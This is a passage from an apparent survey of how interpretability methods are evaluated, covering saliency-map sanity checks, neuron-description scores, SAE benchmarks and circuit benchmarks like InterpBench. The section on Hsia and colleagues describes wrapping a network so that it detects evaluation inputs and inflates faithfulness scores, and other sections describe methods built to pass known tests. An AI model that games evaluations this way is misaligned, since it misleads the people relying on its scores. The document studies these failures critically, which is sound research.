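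Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will also usually dominate the output of a random upper layer. Binder and colleagues considered a single unit with random weights that receives equal numbers of large and small activations. If the large ones are at least ten times the size of the small ones, the small ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more in total.

In some networks, randomising a layer hardly changes the output. Many image classifiers have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 labels remained clearly correlated with the original scores. Since the network was still doing much the same thing, a faithful map should have looked much the same. A noisier map would have changed more and received a better test score.

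These arguments work best for the early stages of the 2018 procedure. They do not explain why Guided BackProp's maps barely changed after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer, because by then no learned φ was left. The occlusion test does not settle which methods are right either. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that a partly blurred photograph is not a realistic input and that different ways of covering a region give different results. They recommend using the randomisation test only to detect whether an explanation responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that do respond.

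### Tasks on which Guided BackProp passes

A map can stay the same under full randomisation because it is right for both the trained and the randomised network, as Yona and Greenfeld argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains a single digit on a blank background, so a network trained to recognise digits should depend on the strokes. A random network may also respond mainly to the strokes, since there is nothing else in the image. If both maps highlight the digit, we can't infer from this whether the method works. The photographs used in 2018 have a similar problem, because they usually show one centred object that matches the label.

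Yona and Greenfeld describe the experiment as a causal graph with four variables: task, image, model and map. The task determines which images occur and what the trained model learns, and the image and the model together determine the map. Yona and Greenfeld argue that the task confounds the effect of the model on the map because it influences both the image and the model. Their remedy is to average the difference between trained and random networks over several tasks in which the same image could occur.

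The effect of randomising the weights depends on what the network had learned to do, so a test on one task cannot show that a method ignores the network in general. "Confounding" is arguably the wrong word for this problem, because the test compares two maps of the same image, and holding the image fixed already blocks the path from the task through the image to the map.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network should need something different from a random one:

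- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell which images were damaged. On intact digits, Guided BackProp's maps for this network clearly differed from its maps for a random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.
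- They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label only the object from one of two groups. The network reached an accuracy of about 77%. Its maps marked the espresso, while those of a random network marked both halves.

Guided BackProp and the plain gradient both passed. The evidence is example maps without similarity scores, but the differences are visible. They are enough to refute the claim that Guided BackProp's output is independent of the model, because a method that always ignored the model could not have produced them.

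The new tasks show that a failure on MNIST does not justify discarding Guided BackProp everywhere, but they do not make it suitable for every use. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues cited theoretical work by Nie and colleagues, who found that under certain conditions Guided BackProp partly reconstructs the input and is unaffected by random weights. Someone debugging an ordinary digit classifier would still get much the same picture from a broken network as from a working one, whether the method or the task is to blame.

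Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the randomisation test, done carefully, is too weak to distinguish between existing methods. Showing that a method always ignores the network would require trying every task, but a single well-chosen task is enough to show that it sometimes uses the network.

### Repairing the randomisation test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the faults that Binder and colleagues had found. Their first repair, the Smooth test, makes 50 slightly noisy copies of each image, averages the maps for these copies, and then compares the averaged maps from the trained and randomised networks. Averaging removes much of the noise that had helped the gradient-based methods. The researchers also randomise the network from the bottom up, so that learned lower layers do not keep passing the same features to random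 upper ones.

In the second repair, the Efficient test, they do not compare maps directly. They sort a map's scores into bins and compute the entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The entropy is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they are spread evenly. They do this for the original map e and for the map ê from a fully randomised network. The result is

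(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e).

A random network's output is less informative, so its map should have higher entropy and the result should be positive. A method that produces pure noise already has high entropy, which leaves little room for an increase, so it no longer gets the best score.

The repairs changed the results. Gradient-based methods did worse once the noise was averaged out, while Guided BackProp hardly changed. On the Efficient test, Guided BackProp ranked above the plain gradient, the opposite of the 2018 finding. No method did best on every network and dataset.

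Hedström and colleagues also included a random map as a baseline, which should rank last. It generally ranked lower on the Efficient test than on the original one, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and one version of LRP ranked below it by small margins. So the repaired test can still rank noise above methods that use the network.

It can also miss a real change. The entropy depends on how many scores fall into each bin, not on where they are in the image. If randomisation moved the highlighted region from the bird to the sky without changing the distribution of scores, the result would be zero.

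The explanations from all ten attribution methods changed to some degree when the researchers randomised the network, so all ten passed the simple test of whether the explanation depends on the weights. Yona and Greenfeld accept this version of the test, as do Binder and colleagues. Hedström and colleagues call the principle important and insightful. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists the randomisation test as a measure of fidelity and cites the later critics alongside the original paper. In 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still advised against basing strong claims about a model's reasoning on a method that is largely insensitive to the model's parameters.

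The original demand was therefore sound, but it rules out very little. The 2018 paper was influential because it appeared to separate good methods from bad ones among those in common use. It separated them by the amount of change, which the critics showed to be unreliable. The defensible form of the test would still reject an edge detector, but few researchers would knowingly use one as an explanation.

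### Scoring the scores

The 2024 researchers used MetaQuantus to check whether their repairs were improvements. Hedström and colleagues had published this framework in 2023 for evaluating any numerical score of an explanation's quality. It is itself a set of failure tests, which check that a score stays stable under small disturbances and responds to large ones.

The researcher adds noise to the image or to the network's weights. A disturbance is minor if the predicted label stays the same and disruptive if the label changes. After a minor disturbance, the quality scores should keep a similar distribution and rank explanation methods in the same order. After a disruptive one, the distribution should shift and the scores should fall. MetaQuantus rates each of these four behaviours between 0 and 1 and reports the average.

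None of the ten scores tested in 2023 came close to 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the two highest results were 0.698 for Pixel-Flipping, an occlusion-style score, and 0.697 for the 2018 randomisation test. The lowest was 0.480 for Faithfulness Correlation, another score meant to measure faithfulness. Scores that check whether the map falls inside the outline of the labelled object responded poorly to disruption. Hedström and colleagues suggest that when the object fills most of the image, even a scattered map falls mostly inside the outline.

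The repaired randomisation tests did somewhat better than the original. Across 16 combinations of dataset, network and explanation methods, each repair beat the original test in 12, and in every combination at least one repair did. But the differences were often small, and the best result was 0.74.

The randomisation test's high result in 2023 is a reason for caution about the MetaQuantus framework, which did not detect a problem with the test. Binder and colleagues had already shown that noise does best on it. Hedström and colleagues state that the framework measures reliability (whether a score behaves consistently), not validity (whether it measures what it should). They also suggest that randomisation scores may do well partly because their definitions include randomness.

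A score could do well on MetaQuantus without looking at the explanation. Suppose it returned the network's confidence in the label the network originally predicted. That confidence would barely move after a minor disturbance and would drop after a disruptive one. Explanation methods would always tie, so their ranking would never change. The score should therefore get close to full marks even though it would be useless.

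### Descriptions of single neurons

Researchers also write short descriptions of what activates a neuron or an SAE feature, and they have many ways to score these descriptions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) expressed 18 of these scores in a common form. Each score compares, across a set of inputs, how strongly the neuron responded with whether the described concept was present.

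An example is a neuron that responds only to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. One common score is recall, here the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept. "Pet" gets 1, but so does "animal", which is too general. Precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. "Pet" gets 1 again, but so does "dog", which is too specific. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs with both the concept and the activation by the number with either. It gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

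Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into failure tests. In the missing-labels test, they started with the correct concept and deleted about half of its labels at random. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the number of labels by adding false ones. Both changes make the description worse, so the score should fall. A score passed if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in simulated neurons that matched their concepts perfectly. These are some of the results for real neurons.

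| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when labels are added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
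| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

Some of the most common practices fail. Showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the description fits measures recall. Top-and-random sampling, in which half the examples are strong activations, comes from a 2023 study of neurons in language models, and well-known SAE studies adopted it. Correlation passes when inputs are sampled uniformly but fails with top-and-random sampling, which overrepresents strong activations so heavily that the score behaves more like recall.

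Most failures occur because many neurons respond to very few inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 inputs out of 10,000, and a description covers those 10 plus 10 others. The description's accuracy is still 0.999, although half the inputs it covers are wrong. F1, which combines precision and recall, falls from 1 to 0.67.

Korznikov and colleagues scored descriptions of SAE features on samples in which half the passages activated the feature. Accuracy on such a sample is essentially what Oikarinen and colleagues call balanced accuracy, which failed the extra-labels test. Some of the descriptions with high interpretability scores, for trained SAEs and baselines alike, may therefore be too general.

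Oikarinen and colleagues state that their tests are necessary but not sufficient, and they also checked whether each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where random guessing gives about 0, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87, AUPRC at 0.84, and F1 and IoU at 0.81. Precision, which had failed the missing-labels test, got 0.80, so failing a test did not always mean doing much worse in practice. Cosine similarity is also very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, a flaw that neither test had caught.

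### Whether the tests of tests need testing

Each of these checks raises the same doubt that prompted it. Researchers tested explanations with a randomisation test, used MetaQuantus to evaluate that test, and ran sanity checks on MetaQuantus. At every level, passing showed only that a particular fault was absent. If we always needed another test before trusting a test, the testing would never end.

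Testing the tests need not go on forever, because some of their faults can be proved. Binder and colleagues needed no further test to show that zero covariance minimises SSIM, and nobody needs one to see that recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score. Both arguments are about formulas that people wrote down, which are much easier to analyse than a trained network. Such arguments can prove that a test has a particular flaw, but not that it has no others.

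The neuron tests go further because the researchers know which description is better. They know this because they began with a definition. Oikarinen and colleagues state that a description should tell people which inputs activate the neuron strongly and which do not. By that definition, deleting half of a correct concept's labels makes the description worse, so a score that does not fall is wrong. Someone with a different aim, such as describing how the neuron affects the network's output, would need different tests.

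The critics of the randomisation test had no such definition for attribution maps. They could show that one measure rewards noise and that another counts blank pixels as agreement. But when the occlusion test favoured Guided BackProp and the randomisation test favoured the gradient, they had no independent account of a correct map to settle the disagreement.

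## How methods come to pass known tests without being correct

A wrong explanation can pass a test by accident, as random noise does on some similarity measures. False passes become more likely once researchers know the test and want to pass it. A developer can build a method around the test, or try several accepted ways of running it and report the most favourable result. Even if no one does either, a field can end up with wrong methods that pass if it tests many methods and keeps whatever passes.

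The general problem is known as Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that patterns in monetary statistics tended to break down when policymakers tried to use them to guide policy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised this to say that any measure stops measuring well once people aim at it. If this holds for failure tests, passing a test is weaker evidence after the test is published than before. How much weaker depends on the test and on what the developer can change.

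### A method built around the randomisation tests

A year after Adebayo and colleagues published their tests, Gupta and Arora's *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposed a fix for methods that had failed. They took the method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient and used it to compute a map for every label instead of only the predicted one. For an image of a 3, the digit was clearly visible in the maps for "3", "5" and "7". They reasoned that a pixel that counts towards every label does little to explain why the network chose one of them.

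Their remedy is a competition between labels. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen label if that score is positive and the highest of any label, or negative and the lowest. The method sets all other pixels to zero.

On a randomised network, this rule removes nearly everything. If the gradients are random, each of the k labels is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, so Gupta and Arora estimate that 1/k of the map survives, or 10% with ten labels. The rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so the share should be closer to 2/k. With the 1,000 labels of a typical photograph classifier, the map is almost blank by either estimate. Gupta and Arora saw this on VGG-19, a standard image classifier, even when they randomised only its final layer, while the original method still showed the bird. They also trained a network on digits with shuffled labels, and the rule removed the outline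 of the 3 that the original method had left.

The new method therefore passes both tests, but for a reason that has little to do with whether its maps are right. A procedure that draws the edges in a photograph if the network is more than 50% confident in its label, and otherwise returns a blank image, would also pass. It would usually outline the bird for a trained network and return a blank image for a random one, even though it has no information about which pixels mattered.

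A blank map may not be the right answer for a partly random network. Binder and colleagues' argument about learned lower layers implies that a faithful map should still show much of the bird when only the final layer is random.

Gupta and Arora knew that a rule which blanks everything would be useless, so they also argued that maps of trained networks stay informative. Their argument relies on a property called completeness, which means that the pixel scores for a label add up to the network's output for that label. In a network of standard rectified units with no constant terms, multiplying the input by λ multiplies the output by λ, so f(λx) = λf(x). Differentiating at λ = 1 gives

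x · ∇f(x) = f(x),

and the left-hand side is the sum of the pixel scores. Real networks do have constant terms, but Gupta and Arora found that the sum still rose roughly in line with the output.

A trained network's output for the chosen label is often two to four times its output for the others. By completeness, the gradient for that label must be correlated with the image, unlike a random gradient. Gupta and Arora modelled this using random vectors with a fixed correlation, and added one rival label that shared half of its important pixels with the chosen label. In simulations, the pixels that remained after the competition between labels still contributed a substantial part of the chosen label's output.

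This supports the claim that something survives, but each label in the model has only one rival, whereas each label in VGG-19 has 999. Gupta and Arora also suggest that labels rarely compete, because if each label relies on a fifth of the pixels, two labels would overlap on only about 4% of all pixels. That calculation assumes that the pixels one label relies on are independent of those another relies on, but the method was motivated by maps in which every label highlighted the same strokes.

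The larger problem is whether the surviving scores are correct, which we can check in a network simple enough to read. Suppose the outputs for two labels are

A = 5x₁ + 3x₂ and B = x₁ + 4x₂,

and both inputs equal 1. The network chooses A, by 8 to 5. If we ask what produced A's output, the answer is 5 from the first input and 3 from the second. If we ask why A beat B, the answer is 4 for the first input and −1 for the second. The competition gives 5 and 0, which answers neither question. It deletes the second input because B wanted it more, even though that input supplied three-eighths of A's output.

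Gupta and Arora's evidence about trained networks is a set of example maps that they judged comparable in quality to the originals. Adebayo and colleagues had warned against judging maps this way. Gupta and Arora's experiments don't test whether the surviving pixels are the ones the network used. Gupta and Arora seem to have seen the limits of the tests, since they end by suggesting that researchers devise less disruptive, subtler checks.

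### Raising a score while the explanations stay the same

A developer who controls the network can improve a score without touching the explanation method at all. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this to two widely used measures of faithfulness for text. Let x be a text, e the words that the explanation highlights, and f the network's confidence in the label it predicted for x. Then

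comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e),
sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x).

Higher values are better for both. If the highlighted words were the reason for the prediction, deleting them should reduce the network's confidence, and keeping only them should preserve it. For example, if a network is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are deleted, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

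Both measures feed the network texts with words missing, which rarely look like anything a person would write. Hsia and colleagues trained a second network, a case detector, to recognise whether a text was complete, was made up only of highlighted words, or had lost its highlighted words. In the last two cases it also had to work out which label the explanation had been for. They then wrapped the original network in a simple program:

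- If the text is complete, return the original network's output.
- If the text contains only highlighted words, return 100% confidence in the label they were chosen to explain.
- If the highlighted words are missing, return 0% confidence in that label.

On ordinary reviews, the wrapped network makes the same predictions as before and receives the same explanations. But comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention weights, which record how much the network draws on each word. For words highlighted at random, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, while the best score without the wrapper was 0.38. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, random highlighting scored 0.91 with the wrapper, and no method scored above 0.15 without it. Sufficiency changed less, because the network was already about 86% confident when it saw only the highlighted words.

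People want an explanation of how the network handles ordinary reviews, and the wrapper doesn't change that. The higher score is arguably accurate for the wrapped network, since deleting the highlighted words from its input does destroy its confidence. But two networks can give the same outputs on every ordinary input and still get almost any pair of scores. The attack is most relevant to leaderboards where developers submit a network together with its explanations. A researcher comparing explanation methods on somebody else's network could not use it.

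Hsia and colleagues also defeated EVAL-X, a test that other researchers had added to catch a known trick. Some systems have one part that selects words and another that predicts the label from them. The first part can encode the label in its selection, for example by picking a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". EVAL-X trains a separate network to predict the label from randomly masked texts, then applies it to the selected words. This network hasn't learned the code, so its accuracy should drop if the selection relies on one.

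The researchers used a code that the independent network could read. They selected the words in each review that were most typical, in the training data, of the label the original network had predicted. With ten words, the independent network was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original network on full reviews. That was within the ten-point drop that Hsia and colleagues allowed. With one or five words, the drop was larger and the test detected the code. The added test therefore ruled out one form of the trick but not a slightly more careful form, in which the selected words still depended on nothing about the original network except its final answer.

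### Searching for the explanation that scores best

Despite these results, an explanation optimised for a faithfulness score can still have value. Zhou and Shah (2022) tested this directly in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They asked why researchers invent explanation methods and then measure their comprehensiveness and sufficiency, when a computer could search for the explanation with the best score.

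They used versions of the two measures that delete or insert words one at a time, in order of importance, and average the change in confidence over all the steps. The score depends only on how the explanation ranks the words. A 19-word sentence, the average length in their collection of film reviews, has about 10¹⁷ possible rankings, too many to try them all. Their program built rankings one word at a time and kept the 100 best partial rankings at each step.

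The search scored 0.720 on the combined measure, while the best existing method, LIME, scored 0.649. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. The search was also slightly faster, at 4.4 seconds per sentence against 4.8.

Zhou and Shah then tried four other tests that the search had not been fitted to. The first measures how often deleting the top-ranked word changes the predicted label. The second measures the share of words that must be deleted before the label changes; a lower share is better. The third measures the correlation between each word's importance and the effect of deleting it alone. For the fourth, they insert words from least to most important and measure how steadily the network's confidence rises.

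| | Fitted score | Top word changes label | Share deleted to change label | Deletion correlation | Insertion correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 | 0.423 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 | 0.342 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 | 0.396 |
| Plain gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 | 0.521 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 | 0.599 |

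The search came first on one of these four tests and third on two. It beat LIME on two and lost to it on the other two, so it did not keep the clear lead it had on the fitted score, but its performance did not collapse either. Occlusion automatically gets a perfect deletion correlation, because it defines a word's importance as the effect of deleting that word alone.

Random explanations did best on the insertion test, and Zhou and Shah traced this to a flaw in the test. In a positive review that calls the plot "a bit boring", a good explanation gives "boring" a negative score and ranks it last. The test inserts the last-ranked words first, so confidence in "positive" falls before it rises. A better explanation makes this dip deeper and so gets a worse result. A random order mixes helpful and harmful words, so confidence rises fairly steadily. An earlier fix ignored words with negative scores.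 But a developer could then subtract a constant from every score until only the top word's score was positive, and get a perfect result as long as deleting that word reduced the network's confidence.

Zhou and Shah also checked whether the search had found rankings that worked only because of odd interactions between particular deletions. They added random noise to each ranking, which should ruin rankings of that kind. The search's performance fell slightly faster than that of other methods on two measures, but it remained competitive even after the noise had swapped many words.

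This experiment probably differs from the wrapper experiment in what the team could change. Zhou and Shah left the network alone and varied only the order of the words, so a high score still required finding words that affected this network's output. Hsia and colleagues changed the network's behaviour on exactly the inputs that the test used. Success on the other tests is also less independent than it looks, since all of them delete or insert words and measure the output. An explanation fitted to one such test is likely to do well on the others.

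### Choosing the settings after seeing the scores

Even an established test involves choices that have no agreed answer. In an occlusion test on images, for example, researchers have to decide how large the covered regions are, what to replace them with, and whether to rescale the attribution scores first. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) lists three sizes and three replacements (blurring and two types of random noise), each with or without rescaling, which gives 18 ways to run the test using options that are all common in the literature.

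They then looked for the settings that most favoured each of three methods. One of them, KernelSHAP, estimates each part's average contribution over many partial versions of the image. These are the results on 500 chest X-rays. A lower score is better because it means the network's confidence fell faster.

| | Usual settings | Chosen to favour LRP | Chosen to favour the gradient | Chosen to favour KernelSHAP |
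|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
| Plain gradient | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
| KernelSHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

Each method beats the others under the settings chosen for it. A paper reporting any one of these columns would look ordinary, and the researchers might not think they had done anything wrong. They might have tried a few settings, found that some gave strange results, and kept the ones that seemed to work.

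Wickstrøm and colleagues could not make every method win by changing the settings. On handwritten digits, they could make LRP or the gradient win, but not KernelSHAP. On images of clothing and on 100 ImageNet photographs, the gradient won under all the settings they selected, although they could sometimes make its lead very small.

Their remedy is to rank the methods under every accepted setting and average the ranks. The gradient had ranked first under the usual settings on three of the four datasets, but it came last in the average over all settings and datasets, behind LRP and KernelSHAP, which were nearly tied. Averaging makes it harder to pick a convenient setting, though it requires many more runs. Someone must also still decide beforehand which settings are acceptable, and a flawed setting that is accepted counts as much as a good one.

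### Keeping whatever passes

Suppose researchers try 20 wrong variants of a method, and each has a 10% chance of passing a test. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Suppose a team tries 20 incorrect variants of a method and, on average, two pass the known tests. If the team also tries one correct variant, which always passes, only about a third of the passing variants are correct. The arithmetic is the same if 20 teams try one incorrect variant each and only the successful teams publish.

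Adding tests helps a great deal if their errors are independent. Requiring a second test with the same 10% rate of false passes reduces the 88% chance to 18%, and a third reduces it to 2%. But if every variant that wrongly passes the first test also passes the others, the chance stays at 88% however many tests researchers add. Tests that all involve deleting words and checking the output are probably closer to this second case.

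Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give a recent example of a field selecting on a narrow measure. According to *SAEBench* (2025), which introduced a standard set of SAE tests, researchers had concentrated on the trade-off between reconstructing the activations accurately and using few features at a time. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, reconstructed activations slightly less accurately than their competitors but separated concepts far better, so researchers who kept only the SAEs with the best reconstruction would have rejected them.

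Researchers responded by adding more tests, but some of the new ones have proved unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the SAEBench measures. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as biographies in which all the doctors are men. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher deletes the SAE features linked to gender. Another, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the features that matter most for recognising one profession and checks that the classifiers for other professions keep their accuracy.

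When these two measures used the 500 most relevant features, scores fell as the SAEs trained, so a developer who used them to choose an SAE would prefer one that had barely learned anything. Chanin also generated artificial data from known features and built a perfect SAE that contained those features. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked this perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, so trying to raise that score could lead researchers away from the correct answer.

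Chance is a problem even for measures that generally rank better SAEs higher. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, three times each with different random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the variants from random variation, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the others, a different variant scored best in each of the three sets of training runs. Someone who trained each variant once and published the best would mostly be reporting a chance result. The most reliable of the newer measures used 113 datasets, while its predecessor used five. More data can therefore probably remove much of this noise, but it would not fix a measure that ranks a perfect SAE too low.

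The scores for descriptions of SAE features have a similar weakness. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) varied the texts, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, on all four scores and both language models tested. On one score for a small model, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. On three of the four scores, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance.

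That is a serious problem for anyone who picks out individual features to study. It matters less for comparisons between SAEs, which usually average over hundreds of features, because random differences between samples largely cancel. Averaging does less to remove the effect of the choice of texts, which moved the small model's mean on one score from 0.57 to 0.71, though on another the range was only 0.66 to 0.69.

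*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) connects these scores to Goodhart's law. A broad phrase can score well for many features at once without identifying any of them. The paper reports a collision rate of 82.1% in a set of descriptions written by human experts, who had plenty of time and no score to maximise. The figure therefore shows how easily vague descriptions arise even without optimisation. The paper predicts that automated systems will do at least as badly, but leaves measuring this to future work.

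These SAE papers show that developers could fit a method to a benchmark and that honest selection would often produce the same result, but none of them documents a developer doing so. The question-answering leaderboard that Schuff and colleagues studied provides more direct evidence of change over time. They had five people rate the output of each of ten submitted systems, and compared the ratings with the leaderboard's main score in successive 12-month windows. The correlation went from moderately positive to weak, and for some ratings it became negative. With ten systems, each window contains few data points. Later systems may also have been closer together in quality, which would weaken the correlation even if nobody had fitted a system to the score. And the ratings measured how good the explanations seemed to people rather than their faithfulness.

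### Tests held back from developers

The standard defence against overfitting in machine learning is to hold back some data and use it only for the final evaluation. This works if researchers use the held-back data once. In practice they tend to check it, adjust their model and check again. Researchers who fix their list of candidate models in advance can correct for the number of models on it, but the usual corrections fail when each model depends on earlier results.

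Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables and assigned labels by coin toss, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-back ones. The analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small threshold in size, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% accuracy on the held-back data.

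The threshold was a correlation of 0.01, and the variables that passed it by luck had an average correlation of about 0.015 in the held-back set. One such variable would raise the apparent accuracy only to about 50.6%, but adding up 500 of them raises it to 63%. The analyst never trained on the held-back data in the usual sense, using it only to confirm what she had already seen.

Dwork and colleagues' solution is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-back data. When the analyst submits a model, the program compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-back data. If the two are close, the program reports only that they agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-back score with some random noise added. The analyst learns very little about the particular held-back examples, so she cannot fit to them. The number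 of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-back set, provided that the analyst does not overfit too often. After she has overfit a fixed number of times, the program stops answering.

The danger may be smaller in practice than this experiment suggests. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning classifiers on the old sets for almost ten years. Accuracy was lower on the new sets, by 11 to 14 percentage points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. But the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old ImageNet set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If later classifiers had been fitted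 to the old images, their gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

This is encouraging for image classification, where the test compares a prediction with the right label. A method can exploit only the chance selection of images in the test set, and a larger or fresher set reduces that chance effect. An explanation test can also have a systematic error that is the same for every image. Gupta and Arora's competition would blank the maps of a randomised network on any new photograph. Hsia and colleagues trained their case detector on one set of reviews and inflated the scores on another, so holding back data did not prevent the inflation in their experiment.

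Researchers would need to hold back the kind of test itself. The randomisation test was new in this sense to the methods that already existed in 2018, because nobody had designed Guided BackProp or GradCAM to pass it. GradCAM's pass was therefore better evidence than a pass a year later by a method built for the purpose. This advantage is hard to keep, since publishing the results usually means publishing the test.

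Zhou and Shah identify a deeper difference between testing predictions and testing explanations. A classifier has no access to the correct labels for its test images, while an explanation method has access to everything used to compute an ordinary explanation score: the network, the input and the explanation. A search can therefore maximise the score.

A test in which researchers plant the answer can hide a method's weaknesses. Zhou and Shah gave film reviews random labels and then inserted a word such as "excellent" or "terrible" to match, so that a network could do well only by using the inserted words. Their search, which was given no information about the insertions, ranked those words at the top every time. When the clue was a whole sentence added to reviews with one of the two labels, 92% of the search's top-ranked words were correct, compared with 84% for LIME. When the clue was a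 choice between small words such as "a" and "the", the search scored only 60%, and the best existing method scored 65%. The search looks for words whose deletion changes the prediction, but this clue depended on which word was used, and deleting "the" does not replace it with "a".

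## Networks and tasks with known answers

Zhou and Shah could grade their explanations of film reviews because they had planted the clue themselves. Other researchers have planted whole algorithms, sets of features and hidden behaviours. In these cases, an explanation is correct if it matches what the researchers planted. It is less clear whether a method that finds planted answers would also give correct explanations of a network that nobody designed.

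### Transformers trained to contain a known circuit

One way to know a network's algorithm is to write it. A tool called Tracr translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. But unlike in a trained transformer, most of the weights are zero and features never share units, so a method that works on Tracr's networks might fail on trained ones.

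In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained more realistic transformers to use the same circuits as the compiled ones. They paired each component of a compiled circuit with a component of the new transformer. During training, they ran both networks on one input, replaced the states of two paired components with their states from another input, and penalised the new transformer if its output differed from the compiled one's. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the outputs match after the same kind of swap.

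This penalty was not enough. The new transformers reached an IIA of 100% on held-out inputs, but components outside the intended circuit still affected the output. To see how this can happen, suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. One component does this, while two others add x and subtract x. If we swap in the first component's state from an input s, the output is

(3s + 2) + x − x = 3s + 2,

exactly as the algorithm predicts. But if we swap only the component that adds x, the output becomes 2x + 2 + s, which is wrong. A researcher who relied on IIA would have had a false pass, because the circuit left out components that mattered.

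Gupta and colleagues added a second training penalty for any change in the output when they swapped the state of a component outside the circuit. They trained the transformers until they passed both kinds of swap test on all the held-out inputs. Of the 86 transformers in the collection, 85 implement short programs and one implements a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found in the language model GPT-2.

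They then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the transformers and scored how well each separated the circuit's connections from the rest. ACDC, which tests whether connections matter by intervening on them, did better than subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. If we picked one score at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found no clear difference between the two. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a version of it that uses integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

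The known answers also depend on which test is used. When Gupta and colleagues replaced a component's activations with their average, only components in the intended circuit affected the output. When they used zeros instead, components outside the circuit also affected it. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

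InterpBench tests whether a method finds the right components, but not whether it identifies what each one does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test the latter. It provides 84 circuits with 163 labelled components, whose roles are known from the original programs. A language model receives a circuit and has to work out each component's role.

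### Importance scores with an answer key

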